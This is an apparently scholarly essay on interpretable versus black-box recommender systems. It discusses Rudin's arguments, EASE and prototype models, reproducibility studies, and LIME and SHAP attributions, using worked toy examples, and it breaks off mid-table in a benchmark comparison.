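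Some philosophers go further and defend explanations that are partly false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that surrogates compute something different from the black box and sometimes give different outputs, but argues that they can still give people a significant degree of understanding. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. Under ordinary conditions their interactions hardly affect the pressure, and ignoring them helps students see what does. LIME similarly sets the influence of minor inputs to zero so that a person can see the major ones.

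The analogy works only if the neglected inputs are minor. Unlike physicists using the gas law, users of LIME often don't know when their method fails. Fleisher concedes that different explanation methods often disagree about the same decision and that successful uses may now be rare. He concludes only that nothing in principle rules explanations out, which is compatible with distrusting most current ones.

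Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem and asks how to distinguish useful distortions from harmful ones. Her examples include a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that saved computing time by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres. As a result, too much of the pollution was attributed to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. For AI explanations, she considers two tests. The first is whether the surrogate gives the same output as the black box for every input. The second is whether the black box's decision stays the same when the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed.

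The toy recommender shows why the second test matters. The explanation "because you watched B and C" treats A as irrelevant, and film T still scores 2 and wins when A is removed. The explanation "because you watched D" fails because removing A, B and C drops T's score to 0. Yet the D rule agreed with the recommender for every existing user. Sullivan finds that the leading methods often fail to meet such standards. She cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85 percent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse.

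Another reply is that interpretable models are simplifications too. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that accepting an interpretable model as a partly accurate picture of the world is much like accepting a post-hoc explanation as a partly accurate picture of a black box. This misses Rudin's concern. The three-rule model may be wrong about who will reoffend, but a defendant who reads it knows exactly why he got his prediction. If a surrogate is wrong about the black box, he may contest a reason that played no part in the decision.

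*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) relies more on results. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they had saliency maps, and another in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. The second result is more relevant here because people who can predict a model correctly have learned something true about it. Better decisions could have other causes, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the misleading highlights showed.

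All of these replies assume that whoever provides the explanation wants it to be accurate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases where the provider's interests conflict with the recipient's, and points out that researchers have repeatedly shown how to manipulate explanation methods. Unlike a physicist explaining gases, a platform that wants a click may well prefer the most attractive of several available explanations, which makes Rudin's distrust easier to justify.

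### Many equally good models

Rudin's claim about accuracy would be more convincing if there were a reason to expect good interpretable models, beyond the cases in which people have found them. She offers one based on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film: many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the best available:

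error(model) ≤ error(best model) + ε

Here ε is the extra error someone is willing to tolerate. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model a person can follow.

Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* why such sets should often be large. When outcomes are partly random, a complex model tends to fit the randomness in its training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of these look about equally good. Simple functions can also often approximate complicated ones closely. She concludes that when the Rashomon effect is large, there is generally no real trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

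In 2001, Breiman argued that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, replied that his company's readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy tabular data, as long as simple models include any that fit on a sheet of paper, not only linear formulas.

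Rudin says her argument does not cover every problem. Complex neural networks dominate problems where the right label is not random, including vision and language. A photograph of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. In an August interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she says her group now has several proofs that simple models perform as well as complex ones under general conditions when the data are noisy. She also says nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them.

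The Rashomon set also creates a difficulty for explanations, because an input that matters a great deal in one good model may not matter at all in another. A platform could truthfully tell a user that its model recommended T because of B and C, even though an equally accurate model would have relied on something else. The explanation would be faithful to the model but a poor guide to the user's tastes. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) address the related problem that equally good models can make different predictions about the same person. They adjust the predictions to reduce the disagreement, then fit a single interpretable model to the result.

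### How far the argument reaches recommenders

Rudin does not object to black boxes for low-stakes predictions. In her interview with AIhub, she names advertising as a field where errors do not matter much and black boxes are "generally fine". Most recommendations of films, songs and shoes seem to belong in the same category.

A feed that hundreds of millions of people read is harder to classify. Each post matters little, but a small bias in the ranking could affect what a large part of a country sees. One of Rudin's examples suggests that she would count at least some such systems as high-stakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality predictions from the company BreezoMeter, which rated the air as good while other models rated it as dangerous. The prediction was dangerous because so many people might rely on it, even though nobody had to act on it and it decided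 nothing about any particular person. News and health recommendations could do harm in a similar way, and job advertisements can matter a lot even to one person.

Rudin's other reason for wanting interpretability is troubleshooting, which matters even when the stakes are low. Engineers at a music service need to know why their recommender has started repeating itself, even if the worst result is a dull playlist. But they can test their explanations on the model, so getting one right the first time matters less for them than for a defendant.

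Rudin's argument about accuracy applies less well to recommenders. She claims that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is smallest for structured data with meaningful features, but a recommender's main input is a list of item identifiers. An interaction history can be laid out as a table, though it may have millions of columns, and looking up the film title behind an identifier doesn't show which quality of the film matters to the prediction. Rudin's three rules work because age and prior offences each summarize something relevant about a person, whereas no single film does that for a viewer's taste.

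On the other hand, recommendation is noisy. Two people with the same history will often click on different things, and so will the same person on different days. By Rudin's reasoning, this should produce many equally good models, some of them simple. But her argument relies on noise making complex models hard to tell apart from simple ones, and a large platform can use billions of interactions to tell them apart. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that interpretable additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, remain competitive on tabular data, particularly for small datasets, while deep networks are generally best where data are plentiful. Rudin's theory therefore doesn't settle whether a simple model can match a complex one in a large recommender.

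A simpler recommender is not necessarily interpretable. The dot product that outperformed neural collaborative filtering is the simpler model, but its embeddings are just as hard to interpret. An interpretable recommender would need inputs or intermediate steps that mean something to a person. Rudin describes an attempt at this for images, a deep network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. The network displays the same comparisons it uses to make its prediction, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

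A readable recommender might also be easier to manipulate. Rudin argues that, in general, a system people can game was probably badly designed. For example, improving a credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. Her argument is less persuasive for a feed, where a spammer can buy fake clicks without making a post any better. A platform could still give an interpretable model to its engineers and auditors without publishing it.

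Rudin proposes two rules for governments. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. For recommenders the weaker rule seems more useful, because nobody has to decide in advance whether a feed is high-stakes or whether interpretability really reduces accuracy. A platform would have to build a serious interpretable alternative and publish the difference in accuracy, and people outside the company could then judge whether that difference justified the black box.

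## Building an interpretable recommender instead

A platform that followed Rudin's weaker rule would need a serious interpretable recommender to compare with its deep one. Researchers have designed several, and nearly all calculate a film's score as a sum of terms that a person can inspect. They differ mainly in what the terms stand for, such as films the user has watched or tags like "science fiction".

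### Item neighbourhoods

The oldest of these designs adds up similarities between films. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, give the usual measure, which for a history of 0s and 1s comes to

similarity(i, j) = viewers of both / (√(viewers of i) · √(viewers of j) + h)

The constant h stops tiny audiences from producing large similarities. Two films with the same three viewers have a similarity of 1 if h is 0, but only 3/13, or about 0.23, if h is 10. Two films with the same thousand viewers still get 0.99. This method, called ItemKNN, scores a candidate by summing its similarities to the films in the user's history, usually counting only the closest neighbours.

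Anyone with the viewing records can check every number in that sum by counting people. But the measure compares only two films at a time. If two films in a viewer's history have nearly the same audience, they give much the same evidence about a third film, and the sum counts that evidence twice.

### EASE

A linear model called EASE corrects the double counting. Steck (2019), in *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data*, keeps a table with one number for every pair of films, but learns all the numbers together. The score of film j is the sum of the weights B_ij over every film i in the user's history. Training chooses the weights that best predict each film in people's histories from the other films there, by minimizing

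‖X − XB‖² + λ‖B‖², with B_jj = 0 for every film j

X is the table of 0s and 1s, B is the table of weights, and the double bars with the 2 mean the sum of the squares of all entries. The number λ, called the regularizer, penalizes large weights. Without the condition on B_jj, the model would predict each film from itself and learn nothing about other films.

With two films, the weight b from film 1 to film 2 has to minimize the sum of (x₂ − b·x₁)² over all users, plus λb². Here x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the user has watched the film and 0 if not. Setting the slope to zero gives

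b × (viewers of film 1 + λ) = viewers of both films

Suppose nine people have watched film 1, six of them have also watched film 2, and λ is 1. The weight is then 6/(9 + 1) = 0.6.

Now add a third film, also with nine viewers, six of whom it shares with each of the other films. The weights from films 1 and 3 to film 2 must satisfy two equations at once:

10b₁ + 6b₃ = 6
6b₁ + 10b₃ = 6

Both weights come to 6/16 = 0.375, so the model gives film 2 a score of 0.75 for someone who has watched films 1 and 3. Adding two separate weights of 0.6 would have given 1.2. The weights are lower than 0.6 because the audiences of films 1 and 3 overlap.

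A weight can also be negative. Suppose that only three people have watched both film 2 and film 3, and that the other counts stay the same. The right-hand side of the second equation is then 3, and the weights become b₁ = 0.656 and b₃ = −0.094. The weight b₃ is negative because, of film 1's nine viewers, only three of the six who watched film 3 also watched film 2, compared with all three who didn't watch film 3. So for someone who has watched film 1, having watched film 3 counts slightly against film 2, even though films 2 and 3 have viewers in common.

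The same reasoning works for any number of films. Let G = XᵀX, a table with each film's viewers on the diagonal and the shared viewers of each pair elsewhere, and let P = (G + λI)⁻¹, where I has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Steck enforces the zero diagonal with one extra unknown per film, γ_j (a Lagrange multiplier), and sets the derivative to zero:

B = P(G − diag(γ)) = I − P·diag(λ + γ)

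The second form follows because G equals P⁻¹ − λI. For B_jj to be zero, λ + γ_j must equal 1/P_jj, which leaves

B_ij = −P_ij / P_jj whenever i and j differ

In the two-film example, if film 2 also has nine viewers, P₁₂ is −6/64 and P₂₂ is 10/64, so the weight is again 0.6. The weights can be computed without trial-and-error training. Steck, who worked at Netflix, computed all of them for a dataset of 463,435 Netflix users in under two minutes.

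The explanation of an EASE score is exact because it is the calculation itself. If film 2 scores 0.75, the explanation is that films 1 and 3 each contributed 0.375. To explain exactly why one film ranked above another, we can subtract one sum from the other, term by term, to see how much each watched film contributed to the difference.

A short message such as "because you watched film 1" is a less complete explanation. About 60 percent of the weights were negative on every dataset Steck tried, and when he set them to zero, accuracy fell to about the level of SLIM, an older linear model that forbids negative weights. An EASE recommendation therefore depends in large part on evidence against films, and platforms seldom have reason to display that evidence.

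A weighted sum can recommend the same films as the toy recommender, even though it cannot reproduce its scores. If B and C each have a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0, film T's score exceeds the rival's 1.5 only when the user has watched both B and C, as in the original table.

### Prototypes

EASE explains a recommendation in terms of individual films, while prototype-based factorization uses typical users or items. *ProtoMF* (Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2022) starts from matrix factorization and adds prototypes, which are learned points among the embeddings. It then replaces each user's embedding with a list of that user's similarities to the prototypes, and a film or song scores highly if its own weights match that list.

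Their slides show a music listener whose similarity scores are 0.93 and 0.80 for two prototypes and at most 0.22 for two others. The prototypes have names like "Grunge-lover" and "Metalhead", and the explanation is that the listener closely resembles two types of user whom the recommended track suits.

*Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the training terms that make such names possible. One pulls each prototype towards the user most similar to it, and another pulls each user towards their nearest prototype. Someone can then look at the users near a prototype and see what they listen to. The similarities are also safer to interpret than those in ordinary matrix factorization. Steck and colleagues showed that the angles between a model's embeddings can change without changing its predictions, but in a prototype-based model the angles are part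 of the score, so changing them would normally change the predictions.

The numbers in a ProtoMF explanation are faithful, but the names given to the prototypes need checking. "Grunge-lover" is somebody's summary of a group of listeners, and the model would make the same recommendations if the label were wrong. *UIPC-MF* (Pan and Soo, 2023) adds weights that connect user prototypes to item prototypes, so a person can also see which types of listener the model associates with which types of music. Pan and Soo report better accuracy than earlier prototype models on three datasets. Melchiorre and colleagues likewise compared ProtoMF with other factorization models, so neither result shows how prototype models compare with deep networks.

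### Additive models and sets of tags

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The curves need not be straight. For example, the contribution of a film's length might rise up to two hours and then fall, which a person could see on a graph. But curves don't help with an interaction history, because each input is always 0 or 1. Such an input uses only two points on its curve, and a single weight describes the difference between them. To represent a combination like B and C in the toy recommender, the designer has to add a term for the pair. A catalogue of 20,000 films has about 200 million pairs, and each film the system scores would need its own set of terms.

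Tags make combinations more manageable. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019), in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation*, built the kind of recommender that Stray and colleagues describe as explainable by design. It works as follows:

1. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and the weight of a tag is the user's average rating of films with that tag.
2. The weight of a pair of tags is the average rating of films with both, minus the weight of the first tag. If a user's science fiction films average −0.5 and those about space exploration average 0.4, the pair's weight is 0.9, and −0.5 + 0.9 gives back 0.4.
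3. The system discards tags that apply to too few of the user's films or whose average is not clearly different from zero. It then picks the statements that cover the most ratings and express the strongest preferences.
4. Templates turn the statements into sentences, such as "You don't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration".
5. A film's score is a sum over the tags in those statements, weighted by the user's preferences.

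In the fully transparent version, the system uses only the five statements it shows. Users can delete one, and the recommendations change accordingly. Radlinski and Balog later proposed recommenders that work entirely from a written profile of the user.

Balog and colleagues asked 122 people to rate films and then check the model's statements about their tastes. Leaving aside the film given as an example, participants fully accepted 57 percent of statements about one tag, but only 34 percent of those about two. The statements were faithful because the model actually used them. But many were wrong about the person or used a tag that did not suit the films, which a user of a black box would have had no way to discover.

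The accuracy results are harder to interpret. On a standard film dataset, the tag model scored 0.228 and a version of SLIM scored 0.359 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for placing good items near the top. But the test counted unrated films as bad recommendations, and users had never rated 85 percent of the tag model's top ten films. In the user study, where participants rated nearly all of the top recommendations, the fully transparent model scored 0.748 and SLIM scored 0.624.

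Most of that advantage came from popularity. The score also includes a term for how many other people liked the film, and without that term the transparent model fell to 0.543. A list of the most popular films, the same for everyone, reached 0.721. None of the five sentences mentions popularity, so even the "fully transparent" version leaves out the part of the score that helped most.

### Whether anyone can read the whole model

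Steck's largest film catalogue had 20,108 titles, so EASE learned about 404 million weights. Judging by its layer sizes, the best deep model in the same comparison, the variational autoencoder of Liang and colleagues, has roughly 24 million parameters, which makes the interpretable model more than fifteen times as large.

*Hierarchical Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Collaborative Filtering* (2023) argues that when explanations refer to individual users or items, it becomes harder to summarize what the model has learned overall as the number of users and items grows.

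Even a single weight is easy to misread, because it measures what one film adds to the prediction once the model has accounted for every other film in the catalogue, not how closely two films are related. In the worked example, the weight from film 1 to film 2 fell from 0.6 to 0.375 when film 3 was added, although the same people had still watched films 1 and 2. If a platform lists a film twice, say in its original and restored versions, each version will get less credit than the film would have had alone. A user who reads the explanation as an account of their own tastes could conclude that neither version mattered much.

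EASE is still far easier to investigate than a deep network. For someone with 50 films in their history, each score is a sum of at most 50 terms. An engineer who wants to know what drives recommendations of film T can sort the weights leading to it. An auditor can add up exactly how much the foreign-language films in users' histories contribute to everything a platform recommends. In a deep network, a film's contribution depends on what else is in each history.

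A person can read the complete reason for each recommendation directly off EASE, so it meets the standard of Rudin's lending example. But a person can't take in the whole model at a glance, as a defendant can with her three-rule model for predicting arrests.

A smaller embedding table would be easier to inspect. Vančura and Spišák (2026) compressed ELSA, a linear recommender already in commercial use, so that each item has only a few nonzero numbers. They cut the size of the embeddings by a factor of ten without losing accuracy, and by a factor of 100 with a 2.5 percent loss. The remaining dimensions group items into segments that a platform could use as rows on its home page. If the segments make sense to people, someone could get an overview of the model by reading a list of segments instead of millions of weights.

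### Accuracy on public datasets

Zhang and Chen say it is controversial whether deep learning improves recommendations at all, and they leave the question out of their survey. Much of the controversy comes from attempts to repeat published experiments.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 papers on deep recommenders from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Carefully tuned simple methods, such as ItemKNN, often outperformed six of the seven. The remaining model clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In one test, the right item was in the top five 42 percent of the time with a deep model, 38 percent with ItemKNN, and 54 percent when everyone was shown the five most popular items.

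The larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 26 papers and added more baselines, including EASE. Simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 deep models the researchers managed to run. They attribute much of the apparent progress to weak comparisons, where the inventors of a new model had not properly tuned the older ones.

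The test somewhat favored the simple models, because each deep model had to beat the best of about a dozen baselines. The study also excluded papers that relied only on companies' private data, so its results are weak evidence about platforms with billions of interactions. Still, the finding reflects badly on the field's history, because for several years researchers gave up interpretability for accuracy gains that often did not exist.

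*Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, the 2020 comparison that favoured the dot product, also showed that a small neural network has trouble even learning to approximate a dot product. This supports using simple models more than it supports using interpretable ones, since both methods rely on embeddings.

Steck's results are more useful for testing Rudin's claim, since EASE does explain its scores. The table gives NDCG for the top 100 recommendations.

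| Dataset | Most popular items | EASE | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.191 | 0.420 | 0.426 |
| Netflix (films) | 0.159 | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| Million Song (music) | 0.058 | 0.389 | 0.316 |

EASE was slightly less accurate on MovieLens, slightly more accurate on Netflix and much more accurate on music. Steck attributes the music result to the greater importance of individual taste, which the poor results from recommending popular songs also suggest. A deep model that compresses each user's history into 200 numbers may lose details that matter, whereas EASE keeps a separate weight for every pair of songs. This enormous table of weights makes EASE hard to read as a whole, but it may also be why the model predicts well.

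### Newer rivals

EASE has performed surprisingly well on data of this kind. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) re-examined HuggingBench, which tests recommendations of resources such as AI models on a sharing site. EASE put 16.8 percent of the relevant items in its top ten, more than any deep model in the original benchmark or in the corrected experiments. The graph network LightGCN was 3.8 percentage points lower. The data are sparse, and many of the items are near-copies of one another, such as compressed versions of the same AI model. Item-to-item methods like EASE do well on such data. But EASE also divides credit most finely among near-copies, so its weights may be least informative to a reader on the data where its recommendations are best.

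*Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Mallea, Nebot and Mugica, 2026) reports higher accuracy than EASE from two other linear models, one based on similarities between users and the other a hybrid of that model and EASE. But recommendations based on similar users are harder to explain. Balog and colleagues, quoting earlier work, point out that people know the films they have watched but not the strangers whom a system considers similar to them.

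Comparisons with language models are less favourable to the simplest designs. A generative recommender produces the name or code of the next item, much as a language model produces the next word. *Token-level Collaborative Alignment for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested several generative recommenders built on language models. SASRec, the transformer from 2018, beat all of them except the paper's new method. It is smaller than they are, but it is also a black box. Models that ignore the order of a user's history did badly, which the paper attributes to the many users and items that appeared only in the test data.

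EASE could not have handled new items either. If nobody has watched a film, its shared counts with every other film are zero, and so are all its weights. New users are much less of a problem because EASE needs only their history and the existing table.

Moon, Park and Lee (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Linear Autoencoders for Recommendation*, try to fix linear models' weakness with rarely chosen items. They keep the model linear but add information that a language model extracts from titles, categories and descriptions. A weight could then reflect what two products are as well as who bought them. The score would still be a sum, but explaining a high weight would require explaining the language model's contribution to it.

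EASE also ignores the order and timing of a user's history, so a film watched ten years ago counts as much as one watched last night. This matters little for someone with stable tastes, but a person who has just bought a tent probably wants a sleeping bag next, and someone who bought both years ago probably wants neither.

Researchers still compare the newest systems with EASE, but they don't always train the models in the same way. *Beyond the Beam* (2026) compared EASE, ItemKNN and SASRec with generative recommenders on Amazon-style shopping categories, including beauty products and toys. The older models were trained on all the accumulated data at once, while the generative ones followed separate procedures for updating an existing model, so a difference in scores could come from the training procedure as well as from the design.

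### At industrial scale

EASE is hard to use with large catalogues because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of items. Ten million items would need 100 trillion weights. Recombee's *Making Linear Autoencoders Work for Large Scale Recommendation Systems* puts the practical limit at tens of thousands of items. Recombee, which sells recommendation software, developed ELSA to get around this limit and says it works for customers with tens of millions of items. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but its claim is still some evidence that linear recommenders are used outside research.

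ELSA stores an embedding for each item and calculates the weights from the embeddings, instead of storing the whole table of weights. A person can still divide a score exactly among the items in a history, but has to take each weight as given, because these embeddings are no more readable than any others. Other variants keep the table and make most of its entries zero. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) names two, MRF and SANSA. A mostly empty table is better for someone who has to inspect the model.

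The largest platforms have been moving toward larger models. *Efficient Sequential Recommendation for Long Term User Interest Via Personalization* (2026) describes HSTU, a transformer-based recommender that its developers scaled up to 1.5 trillion parameters. Its results followed a scaling law, meaning that they improved fairly predictably as the model grew. EASE can't use more computing power in a comparable way, because its size depends only on the catalogue and extra users only make its counts more precise.

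None of this measures what a large platform would lose by using an interpretable model. Yandex's live test, for instance, compared the new transformer with the company's earlier cascade, which was already complicated. A tuned linear model might have done much worse or nearly as well.

The available evidence supports Rudin's claim about accuracy for a fairly stable catalogue where the only data are who chose what. The claim is doubtful where the order of choices matters or new items arrive constantly, and unproven for the biggest platforms. A company with tens of thousands of items has little excuse for not testing it, since EASE has one setting to tune and trains in minutes.

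A platform can also use different models for different stages. Vančura and Spišák designed their compressed model for retrieval, the stage that picks candidates for a slower model to rank. A platform that used such a model for retrieval could state exactly why a film became a candidate. If a deep model then ranked the film first, explaining that ranking would still require a post-hoc method.

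## Crediting a recommendation to items in the user's history

An EASE score has one term for each film the user has watched, and that term is the film's contribution to the score. A deep model has no such terms, so a separate procedure has to estimate how much each film contributed to the recommendation. The result, a number for each film in the history, is called an attribution.

Attribution methods compare the model's output for the real history with its output for altered histories. They differ in which altered histories they use, and the toy recommender shows how much that choice matters. Film T scores A + 2·B·C and is recommended if it scores more than 1.5. The user has watched films A, B and C, so T scores 3.

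### Local surrogates

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple surrogate model around it. For a recommender, the procedure is:

1. Make many copies of the user's history and delete random films from each.
2. Run the recommender on every copy and record T's score.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the real history.
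4. Fit a sum, w₀ + w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C, to the recorded scores. The fitted numbers w_A, w_B and w_C are the attribution.

The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the recommender's score for an altered history z, and g(z) is the surrogate's score for it. The closeness weight π(z) is often exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the real history. A small σ makes the weight fall quickly as D grows. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the number of films the surrogate uses, which keeps the explanation short.

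The toy has only eight possible histories, so we can use them all. If they count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit is

−0.5 + A + B + C

The surrogate gives every film a weight of 1, and its score is off by exactly 0.5 on each of the eight histories. It gives T a score of 1.5 both without A and without B. The real scores are 2 without A and 1 without B, and only removing B loses the recommendation.

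Giving nearby histories more weight helps. If each deleted film divides a copy's weight by four, the attribution becomes 1 for A and 1.6 each for B and C, with a constant of −1.28. The surrogate then scores T at 1.92 without A and 1.32 without B, both on the correct side of 1.5. As distant histories lose all influence, the attribution approaches 1, 2 and 2, which are the drops in score from deleting each film alone. These add up to 5, although T scores only 3, because B and C each get full credit for the same 2 points.

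LIME can also miss influential items if it explores a very narrow neighbourhood. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the model's output may be flat there. For example, deleting two or three films from a history of several hundred may hardly change the score, even if the films in that history together affect it a great deal.

Someone using LIME also has to choose which output to explain. Suppose we fit the surrogate to whether the system recommends T (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't) and again weight all eight histories equally. A now gets 0, and B and C get 0.5 each. This attribution is much better for a user who asks why T beat the rival, while the first one suits a user who asks where T's score came from.

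LIME can only test a sample of the possible deletions from a real user's history, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting the surrogate has several sources of uncertainty, which a list of weights does not reveal.

### LIME-RS and the test of its stability

*Towards explaining recommendations through local surrogate models* (Nóbrega and Marinho, 2019) adapted LIME to recommenders as LIME-RS. The method originally credited features of the recommended item, such as a film's genres. Randomly changing those features could produce impossible examples, such as *The Matrix* as a Western, so LIME-RS samples real items from the catalogue, choosing popular items more often.

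In *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2021) tested LIME-RS explanations on three film datasets. They used two simple content-based recommenders, a neighbourhood model and a model that placed users and films in a shared space of content features. For each user's top recommendation, they ran LIME-RS ten times with different random seeds and measured how often the most common genre at each position in the explanation appeared there.

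For the neighbourhood model, the first genre was the same in about 88 to 92 percent of runs, depending on the dataset, but the fifth in only 56 to 58 percent. The explanations were more consistent for the other model, with 89 to 97 percent agreement on the first genre and 78 to 91 percent on the fifth. A user who reloaded the page would usually see the same main reason but might see different minor ones.

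The second test, called adherence, checked whether the genres in the explanation belonged to the recommended film. On the larger MovieLens dataset, the top genre was wrong in 28 percent of explanations for the neighbourhood model and 54 percent for the other model. None of the top three genres was right in 5 percent of explanations for the neighbourhood model and 11 percent for the other. Results varied a lot between datasets. On Yahoo! Movies, the other model's top genre was wrong in only 10 percent of explanations.

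These figures suggest that LIME-RS was often describing something other than the recommended film, though they don't measure faithfulness, because they compare the explanation with the film's listed genres and not with the model's computation. Sampling by popularity is a likely cause. The popular films in the sample need not resemble the recommended one, so the surrogate may describe what the model recommends to this user in general. Chanson, Labroche and Verdeaux warn in *Towards Local Post-hoc Recommender Systems Explanations* that local surrogates can capture a black box's general behaviour in this way, and they consider the problem harder for recommenders.

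The study also shows that stability is weak evidence of accuracy. For the second model on the larger MovieLens dataset, LIME-RS gave the same first genre across repeated runs 89 percent of the time, yet that genre was wrong in more than half of the explanations.

Neither recommender used deep learning, and both performed poorly. They scored 0.023 and 0.017 on NDCG, compared with 0.085 for a list of the most popular films on the same MovieLens data. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2022) repeat the figures in a shorter paper, *An analysis of local explanation with LIME-RS*, and conclude that the method's behaviour depends strongly on the model it explains. It would be unwise to apply the percentages to a modern system.

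Later researchers have also used the name LIME-RS for a rather different procedure from the one the 2021 results describe. In recent benchmarks, LIME-RS deletes items from the user's history and credits the recommendation to those items, as in the toy example.

### Shapley values

LIME's closeness weights are a matter of judgment. Shapley values, which come from the game theory of dividing a group's earnings among its members, replace them with a fixed rule. Start with an empty history, add the films one at a time, and note how much each raises the score. A film's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. The toy has six:

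| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever of B and C comes second gets all 2 points, so they share the credit equally. For a history of M films, the same average is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

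The sum covers every set S of films that leaves out film i, and |S| is the number of films in the set.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the explanation method SHAP on these values and showed that no other additive attribution meets three conditions. The contributions plus the score of the starting point must equal the score being explained. A film absent from the history must get no credit. If the model changes so that a film contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit must not fall.

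They also found that LIME's own fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the weight of an altered history with s films is

(M − 1) / [ (M choose s) · s · (M − s) ]

This weight is infinite for the empty history and the full one, so the surrogate must match the recommender exactly on both. The other six histories in the toy example count equally, and the fit becomes 0 + A + B + C. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), reports that this choice of weights significantly affects which inputs get the credit when inputs interact. In the toy example, it gives each item a credit of 1, while LIME gives them 1, 1.6 and 1.6.

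The three conditions ensure that credit is divided fairly, but not that the attribution reliably predicts what would happen if a film were removed. A user who subtracts B's Shapley value of 1 from T's score of 3 gets 2, and would expect T to win even without B. But removing B lowers T's score to 1, and T loses. The new surrogate is exactly right on four of the eight histories and off by one point on the other four. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats SHAP's regression as one of a family of linear fits to a black box, each defined by its choice of alterations, weights and error measure. On this view, a Shapley value is the result of one such set of choices.

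Anyone using SHAP still has to decide how to treat a missing film. The calculation above treated it as one the user hadn't watched. Lundberg and Lee instead define the score for a partial history as the model's average output given the known inputs. Suppose that half of all users have watched each film, independently of the others. T's average score is then 0.5 + 2·0.25 = 1, and the Shapley values become 0.5 for A and 0.75 each for B and C. They add up to 2, which is T's score for this user minus the average. B and C now count for more than A, even though the model and the user's history are the same as before.

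Viewing choices are not independent, since people who have watched the second part of a trilogy have usually watched the first. Accounting for this requires estimating what else people with a given partial history have watched. Lundberg and Lee suggest assuming independence as an optional simplification.

### The cost of SHAP, and how it compares

An exact calculation needs the score of every subset of the history. A history of 95 films, about the average in the MovieLens data that many researchers use, has 2⁹⁵ subsets, or roughly 4 × 10²⁸, so practical versions score only a small sample of them. Another version, Deep SHAP, passes credit backwards through the network's layers. This is faster, but it treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear.

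Zhong and Negre (2022), in *Shap-enhanced counterfactual explanations for recommendations*, applied Shapley values to recommenders with a method known as SHAP4Rec. The method was originally meant to help find changes to a user's history that would alter a recommendation. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes their contribution as ordering the interactions used in such a search. Later benchmarks use the Shapley values themselves as explanations.

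Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, compared SHAP with the newer, history-based LIME-RS. They deleted each user's history in ten equal steps, starting with the items given the most credit, and recorded the share of steps at which the recommended item stayed in the top three (lower is better). The table shows the results for matrix factorization and includes LXR, which trains a separate network to produce explanations.

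| Dataset | LIME-RS | SHAP | LXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fashion | 0.147 | 0.131 | 0.116 |
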